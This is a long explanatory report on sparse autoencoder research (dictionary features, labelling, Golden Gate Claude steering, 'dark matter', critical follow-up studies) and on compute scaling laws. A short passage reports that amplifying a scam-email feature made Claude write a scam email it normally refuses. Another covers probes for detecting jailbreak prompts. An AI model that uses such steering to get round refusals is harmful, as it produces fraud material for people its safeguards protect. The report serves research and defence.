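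In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the OpenAI work on GPT-4, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the squared error alone. In the example, with k = 1, training would settle on 5 instead of 4.9. This method removes shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active entries directly. But every token gets exactly k entries, whether it is a comma or a physicist's name, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal.

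Google DeepMind used a third method, called JumpReLU. Each entry becomes zero if it falls below its own learned threshold, and the penalty depends on the number of active entries, not their size. In the example, the penalty would be 0.2 for one active entry and 0.4 for two, so there is again no reason to shrink them. The number of active entries can differ from token to token.

### Where the labels come from

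Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. After training, each feature is identified only by a number, such as 31,164,353 in Anthropic's largest dictionary, and researchers work out what it stands for by collecting the texts on which it is most active. Google DeepMind describes one feature that is active on "hot cakes", "knock their socks off" and "hit the nail on the head", and appears to be about idioms.

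Nobody can read the examples for millions of features, so language models do most of the labelling. In one common test, a model writes an explanation from a few examples, then uses only that explanation to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The label is scored by how accurate those predictions are. For four features with simple meanings, Templeton and colleagues also asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activations of each feature matched the proposed label. Strong activations matched very well, but weak ones often did not. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

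A label can pass such a test and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores well because the scoring method mostly checks whether the explanation covers the cases where the feature is active, and barely penalizes it for covering other cases. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

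The opposite error, where a feature is inactive even though its subject is present, is harder to measure. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a basic check, as it was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a collection of informal research notes, describes a more systematic test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched 160,000 snippets of text for each of four subjects. It found too few snippets about the bridge to support a conclusion. For the other three subjects, the label did not fully describe when the feature was active, and several features seemed to share one broad subject. The one-word names used in demonstrations are therefore hypotheses about features, and although some have been tested well, most have hardly been tested.

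### What the three laboratories built

The viewer correctly wrote in their notes that Google DeepMind released over 400 autoencoders and that Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method to millions of features.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2, three sizes |
| Published | May 2024 | June 2024 | July 2024 |
| Entries per dictionary | about 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million | about 16,000 to 1 million |
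| Layers covered | one, in the middle | one, five sixths of the way through | all in the two smaller models, three in the largest |
| How entries stay sparse | penalty on their size | only the k largest survive | learned thresholds, penalty on their number |

Anthropic had earlier applied the method to a model with a single layer, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* showed that it also works on a commercial model, which had been an open question. The features respond to quite abstract things. One is active on many kinds of error in code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero, in three programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

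The features also differ from neurons, as you would expect from the video's account of superposition. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. When Claude 3 Opus explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activity, it did significantly better on the features.

The "millions of features" include many that were never active in testing and probably many that overlap. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million entries were dead, meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were. OpenAI reduced the share of dead entries to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead entries to predict the remaining error. Without such measures, up to 90%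 of entries died. DeepMind counts more than 30 million features across its 400 autoencoders, but many of them probably overlap, since neighbouring layers hold much of the same information.

Even 12 million features don't cover all the information in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether something had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rule of thumb, finding a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion working entries. The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did. Google DeepMind's set took over a fifth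 of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and it covers much smaller models than Claude.

A direct way to test an autoencoder is to replace the original vector with its reconstruction while the model runs. If the dictionary captures everything that matters, the model should predict the next token as well as before. When OpenAI did this with the 16-million-entry dictionary, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. That is a large decline for a model of that kind, though it doesn't mean GPT-4 lost nine tenths of its ability, because loss falls only slowly as computing power grows.

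The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting the whole residual stream to zero. Zeroing the stream wrecks the model completely, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues give the 98.2% only in a footnote and explain why they don't trust it.

Anthropic instead reported that its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, with fewer than 300 features active per token on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the GPT-4 result, because a small error in an important direction can harm the model's predictions more than a large one elsewhere. Google DeepMind also found that variance and loss didn't match in Gemma. Autoencoders on the residual stream raised the loss more than those on the output of a single MLP or attention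 block, although they explained about as much variance. The team's explanation is that every later layer reads from the residual stream, whereas one block adds only a small part to it. The loss rose least on mathematics exercises and most on multilingual debates from the European Parliament, probably because the autoencoders were trained mainly on English.

The features may not be as clean as the examples suggest. OpenAI's researchers reported that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic, meaning the features still responded to more than one kind of thing. They hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would fix this. Google DeepMind called sparse autoencoders "still an immature technique" and noted that researchers had no agreed way to measure how good one is.

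The Gemma autoencoders in the video are no longer the newest. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a second version came out in 2025 and covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also makes far more use of transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Google DeepMind recommends transcoders for tracing behaviour that takes several steps, such as a refusal.

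### Turning a feature up

In the last note, on steering at 9:05, the viewer writes that researchers can control a model's behaviour directly by clamping a feature (holding it at a fixed value while the model runs), and that the demonstrations use Claude and Gemma.

Anthropic's procedure has four steps:

1. Run the autoencoder on the residual stream and split each vector into the reconstruction and the error that remains.
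2. Replace the value f of the chosen feature with a fixed value c.
3. Rebuild the vector and add the original error back in.
4. Let the later layers continue from the changed vector, and do the same at every token.

Because the error goes back in, nothing changes except along the feature's own direction d. The new vector is

x + (c − f)d.

Steering this way changes a vector much less than replacing it with its reconstruction would, which explains how steering can work even with a dictionary that doesn't account for a third of the variance.

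To steer the model, Anthropic's researchers usually had to set a feature to a value beyond any it reaches on real text. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and repeated one token forever. The researchers suspect that steering needs large values because it changes only one feature, while related features normally occur together.

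In the invented example, suppose that the Golden Gate Bridge entry never exceeds 5 on any text. A passage about another bridge has the vector (3, 0), and its Golden Gate Bridge entry is 0. Clamping that entry to ten times its maximum gives (3, 0) + 50 × (0.6, 0.8) = (33, 40), a vector about 17 times as long as the original, with only a small part of it coming from the other bridge. A real vector has many more dimensions and holds many other features, so the clamped feature dominates it less, but Anthropic did use ten times the maximum when Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

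A few days after the paper appeared, Anthropic let the public talk to such a model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on the bridge's toll, and it answered a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In his own post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) describes asking the model to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was Golden Gate.

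Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change", unlike telling the model to pretend or retraining it. The intervention was precise in that it changed a single direction, but its effect was broad, since Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers to most questions, whether or not it was relevant. The demonstration does show that the direction influences what Claude writes, in a way that matches the label researchers had derived only from the texts that activate it. This is good evidence that the label is roughly right, but little evidence about whether anyone could use the feature to make a small, useful adjustment.

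The feature for errors in computer code allows a finer test, because raising and lowering it both change Claude's output. When the researchers raised it on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. After they added an extra prompt symbol at the end, Claude also rewrote the code correctly, though this result depended heavily on the exact prompt.

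A simpler way to steer a model, without an autoencoder, is to take the average activation vector for a few texts that contain a concept, subtract the average for texts that don't, and add the difference to the model's vectors. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with feature steering on seven concepts. The simpler method worked equally well for two and failed for the other five. But they had chosen concepts for which feature steering already worked, and they gave the simpler method only a handful of examples. They say it might do as well or better with more examples.

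"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports features for deception, flattery and biological weapons. Strengthening the feature for scam emails led Claude to write one, which it would normally refuse to do. However, the paper states that the work does not show any feature to be useful for safety, and warns that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

### Two kinds of dark matter

Olah proposed the term in a July 2024 *Circuits Updates* note titled "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?". Anthropic's dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there and which streets cross. Olah argues that if each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the roughly 13 million that researchers had found. That would be more than a billion features,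 most of them extremely rare. Olah compares the autoencoder to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars, and suggests that some features may be too rare for anyone ever to resolve.

Olah uses "dark matter" in astronomers' original, broader sense of matter they could not see but whose effects they could observe. The comparison fits in that Claude's answers about coffee shops are an observable effect. But the argument assumes that knowing a place requires a separate feature for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. A model could know its coffee shops through similar combinations, in which case there would be fewer missing features than Olah estimates. Olah says only that his account may be true, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole collection of notes like remarks at a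 lab meeting.

Other researchers use the same name for the part of an activation vector that an autoencoder fails to rebuild. Missing features would contribute to this error, but other things could too. OpenAI's results had already suggested this. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, and the fit was much better with a term that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. With 128 active entries, their constants put this term at about 18% of the variance. If the formula holds at larger sizes, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave that much unexplained.

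Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this remainder in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the Google DeepMind autoencoders for Gemma 2 that Welch presents, along with some for Meta's Llama 3.1. They computed the error for about 247,000 activation vectors and measured how much of it a linear formula could predict from the original vector. They fitted the formula on 150,000 vectors and tested it on the rest.

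The formula predicted roughly half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the layer and the autoencoder. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with 70% to 95% of the variation in size explained. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that there are whole regions of the activation space that autoencoders largely fail to learn.

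The unpredictable half of the error matters more for the meaning of dark matter. In the middle layers, its size stayed about the same when the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active entries per token didn't change. A larger dictionary learns features that a smaller one missed, so error made up of missing features should shrink, but only the predictable part did. The team concluded that most of the undiscovered features are in the predictable part, and that the rest of the error may be something an autoencoder cannot express as a sum of a few directions.

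They tested this by training new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and in some other layers the unpredictable part shrank a little with larger dictionaries. So the evidence supports two kinds of error but doesn't establish what the unpredictable kind is. The unpredictable part raised the model's loss about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise. A better method of choosing the active entries reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

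According to the viewer's note at 1:26, the video uses the term as Olah does, for features that researchers know exist in a model but have not extracted. This is a fair summary, though somewhat firmer than the original, where Olah only presumes that the missing features exist. The viewer doesn't mention reconstruction error in the notes on the first nine minutes. Welch may discuss it in the remaining fifteen, or discuss the paper that Engels and colleagues published two months before the video came out.

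The difference matters in practice for a viewer who remembers only the definition. In Olah's account, the unexplained part of a model consists of rarer features like the Golden Gate Bridge, and the obstacle to finding them is the cost of a larger sparse autoencoder. The evidence from Gemma suggests that a sparse autoencoder of any size would miss some of the unexplained part, so researchers would need a different method to find it.

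## Do extracted features do what the videos suggest?

Someone who has watched Claude call itself the Golden Gate Bridge could easily conclude that features are the real units of a model's thought and that people can control the model by turning them up or down. In notes on *The Dark Matter of AI*, one viewer wrote that researchers can control behaviour directly by clamping a feature, which is close to the second conclusion. Most of the studies that test these beliefs appeared from January 2025 onwards, so the makers of the two 2024 videos could not have known about them.

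### Steering compared with simply asking

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared feature steering with other ways of making a model bring up a subject. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters at two layers each, using Google DeepMind's autoencoders. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of the autoencoder's features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it.

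The model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept while a method tried to work the concept into the answers. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c,

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. For each steering method the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

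They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher value than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
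| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which AxBench introduced, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples.

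An answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most one answer in six earned any points. With prompting, at least 44% did. The low average is compatible with Golden Gate Claude, which mentioned the bridge even when it was irrelevant, because answers score lower on AxBench if they stop addressing the instruction. Stronger steering made Gemma follow instructions less well with every method the researchers used.

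Anthropic's researchers had tried difference in means, a simpler method than feature steering, with only a handful of examples. With 72 texts that contain a concept and 72 that don't, difference in means beat feature steering on average.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the machine-written labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Prompting is also hard to beat on a model trained to follow prompts. But anyone who wants to control a chatbot can write a prompt, so prompting is the right comparison for most purposes. AxBench doesn't test models that ignore their instructions, where steering might matter most.

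Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the choice of features. Labels come from the texts that activate a feature, and these may reveal little about what the feature makes the model write. For example, when they strongly raised a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that responds to the word "primary", the model repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature for hair in layer 22 worked much better. At the right strength, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. Features that both respond to a word and promote it were rare.

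Arad and colleagues amplified each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and kept only those that made the expected words more likely. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the features that passed scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. They call this a two- to threefold improvement. However, their scores without the filter were 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter explains only part of the gain. The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, and in a broader sample, a threshold one-tenth as strict removed about 60% of features. Prompting the model scored higher than the filtered features, at about 1.07 for both layers.

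A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written labels with the subject tags that users give posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that are active on posts with a particular tag, kept the best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, feature steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

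Their tags, such as "baseball", are probably easier than AxBench's concepts, since prompting scored higher on them too. The method also needs labelled posts, although much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders is that they don't need labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think this makes it less useful in products.

Researchers are still working out how to choose which feature to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features that best match a behaviour statistically are not reliably the best ones for steering it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the dictionary alone how strongly a feature must be pushed. The closeness of neighbouring directions partly predicted this, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in magnitude.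 In Qwen3-8B, it predicted only whether a feature would respond to steering at all.

### Features as detectors

A feature that steers badly might still be useful for detecting a concept. In AxBench, features chosen by their labels were poor detectors. When the researchers chose features using labelled examples instead, the detection score rose to 0.917, about what counting words achieves. Steering didn't improve, which fits Arad and colleagues' distinction between what activates a feature and how it affects the model's output.

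Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more practical test in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues compared how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation vector with a list of weights, as a neuron does, but researchers fit its weights directly to labelled examples.

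The team trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and then tested them on other datasets with other jailbreaks. They expected the autoencoder to do better there. A detector built from a few meaningful features should have less room to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The opposite happened:

- The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts.
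- A detector that used a single feature could not even fit the training prompts.
- Detectors with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones.

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original vectors. This lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones, so the original Gemma autoencoders evidently lose some information about harmful intent.

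The team could not say why the features fell short. Gemma may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe would be combining many small clues, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn. Either way, a linear probe is the better starting point for an engineer who needs a detector.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar result over many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong, simple method to compare against. They do not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

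Because of these and other negative results, Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that such methods were unlikely to be a game changer soon and "plausibly never will be", and they thought the field had invested too much in them. They refer readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey led by Lee Sharkey, for a longer list of faults.

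Nanda helped build the Gemma autoencoders and also co-authored the Kantamneni study, so the criticism comes partly from people who had good reason to hope for the opposite result.

### Are features the model's own units?

If extracted features were what the videos suggest, a larger dictionary would add missing features and leave the existing ones unchanged, two training runs would produce the same features, and an autoencoder would find nothing similar in a model with random weights. Researchers have tested all three predictions, and each fails at least in part.

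In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between dictionaries of different sizes, mostly for the small version of GPT-2. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved its reconstructions, so the smaller one had missed something. Other features only repeated what the smaller dictionary already had, in finer pieces or new combinations. The team then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

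The pressure for sparsity explains the combined features, as it did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. With three colours and three shapes, six features can describe every coloured shape, but each shape needs two active features. With nine features, one for each combination, each shape needs only one. A large dictionary may therefore learn a "blue square" feature even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues, who include Nanda, advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose whichever suits the task.

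Splitting a feature can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words that start with a capital L and a small l, both easy to recognise. They also found a more troublesome effect they call absorption. One feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary seems to mean "starts with S", but it does not activate on the word "short". A feature for that one word activates instead.

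The penalty favours merging the entries for two properties when one always comes with the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose that being "short" and starting with S have perpendicular directions of length 1. If each property has its own entry with a value of 1, a penalty on size totals 2. A single merged entry, pointing halfway between the two directions, rebuilds the same vector with a value of √2, which reduces that penalty to about 1.4. A penalty on the number of active entries falls from 2 to 1.

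The team checked that the information had moved. Switching off the "short" feature greatly weakened Gemma's preference for the correct first letter, but had no such effect once they removed the S direction from that feature. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested. A feature labelled "deception" could have similar gaps that its label would not reveal. According to Smith and colleagues, a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, seems to reduce the problem substantially.

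Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on identical data and changed only the random numbers they started from. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. In Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. In the smaller Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42%. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a given run's features appeared in none of the others.

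Some of the unshared features had good labels, so a feature can make sense to people and still depend on chance. Autoencoders with the original penalty on size, the kind Anthropic used for Claude, were more stable than the kind OpenAI used for GPT-4. But stability fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's dictionaries were far larger than any in this study.

A later study makes the problem look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features came back nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly tracked punctuation and fragments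 of words.

Together, the unstable features also covered much the same part of the activation space in each run, even though the individual features differed. Gerasimov and colleagues got their 75% from a small, old model and dictionaries of 16,384 entries, so the figure may not hold for larger models or dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a more pessimistic claim in its subtitle, that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

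*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to the third prediction. The researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on these models, and had a language model label the features. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained version.

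A random network has learned nothing, but it may pass on patterns already in the text. A feature can then be active on one particular word, and a label that names the word will score well. However, features in later layers became less tied to single words only in trained models. Heap and colleagues therefore showed that a good label score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, not that the features of trained models are meaningless.

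In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, every direction in the dictionary had to stay within 37 degrees of a random starting direction. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal ones. A successful edit in a demonstration like Golden Gate Claude therefore does not prove that the feature is one of the model's own units.

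The same team also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so they could check which features an autoencoder recovered. When some features were common and others rare, as in real text, the best of four designs recovered 43% of them and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Yet every design explained 71% of the variance. Features may be easier to separate in real models, which have thousands of dimensions, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can rebuild vectors fairly well using features other than the ones that made them.

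Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", which fits these results well. The stable features reflect real structure in the model's activity, but how finely an autoencoder divides that structure depends on the dictionary's size, the penalty and sometimes chance.

### Why researchers still use them

Sparse autoencoders also helped researchers find a mistake in their data during the project that led Google DeepMind to give autoencoder research a lower priority. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probes as well. Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws with simpler methods too. But a linear probe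 needs examples of a known problem, so an autoencoder has an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because its list of active features may point to something unexpected.

Smith and colleagues therefore kept using autoencoders, mainly to investigate puzzling behaviour. They also mention signs that features could help investigators audit a model for hidden problems. A feature with an imperfect label can still give an investigator a lead, provided someone checks it by another method.

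The same team nevertheless built the larger set for the Gemma 3 models, Gemma Scope 2, and released it in December 2025. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they were responding to a surge of work that uses autoencoders to study complex behaviour. The release gives more attention to chat models, which had been a weak point in the test on harmful prompts. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets the public explore safety-relevant features in the largest of these models. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes Google DeepMind as saying that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

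Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that the team has given basic research on tools such as autoencoders a lower priority, so the release was not a change of mind. The team seems to regard autoencoders as worth using, but no longer as the main route to understanding a model.

### What this means for the videos

Sanderson's statements hold up best because they are mostly about neurons. Individual neurons still rarely represent one clean feature, and none of these studies contradicts the idea that a feature may be spread across many neurons. "Sparse autoencoder" is still a sensible search term, though a viewer who looks it up now will find debate about the method as well as explanations of it.

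The notes on Welch's video need more qualification. Anthropic and OpenAI did scale the method to millions of features in the sense of dictionary entries, but these aren't necessarily concepts that the model itself uses as units. The definition of dark matter as features nobody has extracted yet also needs qualification, because it suggests a fixed list that researchers are gradually completing. The video's demonstrations show that clamping a feature changes what a model writes, but "control" is too strong a word for a method that usually works less well than a written request.

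Neither channel seems to have made a video about these results, although Welch returned to interpretability in December 2025.

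## Does "AI can't cross this line" describe a limit on AI?

Welch Labs' video *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why* came out on 13 September 2024. It covers how well models predict rather than what happens inside them, but it is relevant to opacity because researchers can forecast a large model's loss from a one-line formula without knowing how the model achieves it. The line in the title is real, but it slopes downwards, so it isn't a level at which AI stops improving.

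### The curves and the line beneath them

A language model's loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss falls as p rises, from 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 to 0.69 at 0.5 and 0 at 1. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

The graph originated at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They drew one curve per model, with the compute used so far on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios.

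Each curve falls and then flattens. A small model's curve flattens early because the model has too few weights to do much better. A larger model needs more compute before its loss drops much, but it ends at a lower loss. The compute-efficient frontier runs along the underside of all the curves and shows the lowest loss that any of the models reached with a given amount of compute. It keeps falling where the single curves flatten, because a larger model then has the lowest loss.

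For models of the best size, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the frontier with a power law,

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C is the compute and C₀ is about 310 million petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The formula gives these values:

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss | Perplexity |
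|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 5.4 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed roughly 3,600 petaflop-days.

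To halve the loss, a company would need about a million times (2²⁰) as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* therefore treats the same graphs as evidence that the improvement, though steady, is very inefficient.

According to Kaplan and colleagues, a lab gets the most from its compute if it stops training before the loss curve flattens, when the loss is still about 10% above the value the model would eventually reach. Compared with the more usual practice of training to within 2%, this requires a model 2.7 times as large but uses 65% less compute to reach the same loss.

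### How people misread the title

Someone who sees only the title will probably imagine a horizontal barrier. The Maso Campus blog's summary of Welch Labs' video describes the frontier as a "performance limit beyond which their error rates cannot decrease", but then contradicts this by mentioning consistent gains from larger models. Another summary also says that errors level off at the frontier, then reports a few paragraphs later that GPT-3's curve had not yet flattened. Both confuse the curve of a single model with the frontier, which is the line beneath all the models' curves.

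The video seems to have no published transcript, but Welch's written comments on it don't support reading "can't cross" as a limit on AI. In the Welch Labs description, he asks, "Have we discovered an ideal gas law for AI?", which is a question about why the pattern is so regular. He also gives evidence against "can't cross" at the end of his references, which few viewers will open. There he links two papers from 2022 that "appear to pass the compute efficient frontier". One is about discarding less useful training examples, and the other adds a short extra round of training with a different objective.

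The frontier shows what researchers achieved with one training recipe, and the 2020 paper doesn't show that a better recipe is impossible. The team found an inefficiency in its own recipe. Most runs processed the same amount of text between weight updates, although the most efficient amount depends on the loss, so the team adjusted the curve to correct for this.

### A better recipe

DeepMind made a larger correction. Under the OpenAI formula, a lab with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the number of training tokens should each grow about 3.2 times.

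Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Labs usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, having found that the schedule made little difference to fully trained ones. They therefore measured the loss at smaller amounts of data partway through a schedule, when the learning rate was still too high. A run planned for that amount of data would have reached a lower loss. Most of the OpenAI models were also quite small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the frontier bends slightly at larger sizes.

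To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much data and did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. The line had moved because researchers learned to divide the same compute better between model size and training data.

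Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. Companies now often use far more than 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this to get a small model that is cheap to run, and that 20 is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Companies therefore choose to train models that lie above the frontier.

### The floor that language sets

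The 2020 formula can't hold forever, because with enough compute it would bring the loss down to zero. Text is not fully predictable. If two words are equally likely to come next, the best possible model gives each a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.69. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore added a floor:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the team fitted to its results. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which the team estimated at 1.69, equivalent to a perplexity of 5.4.

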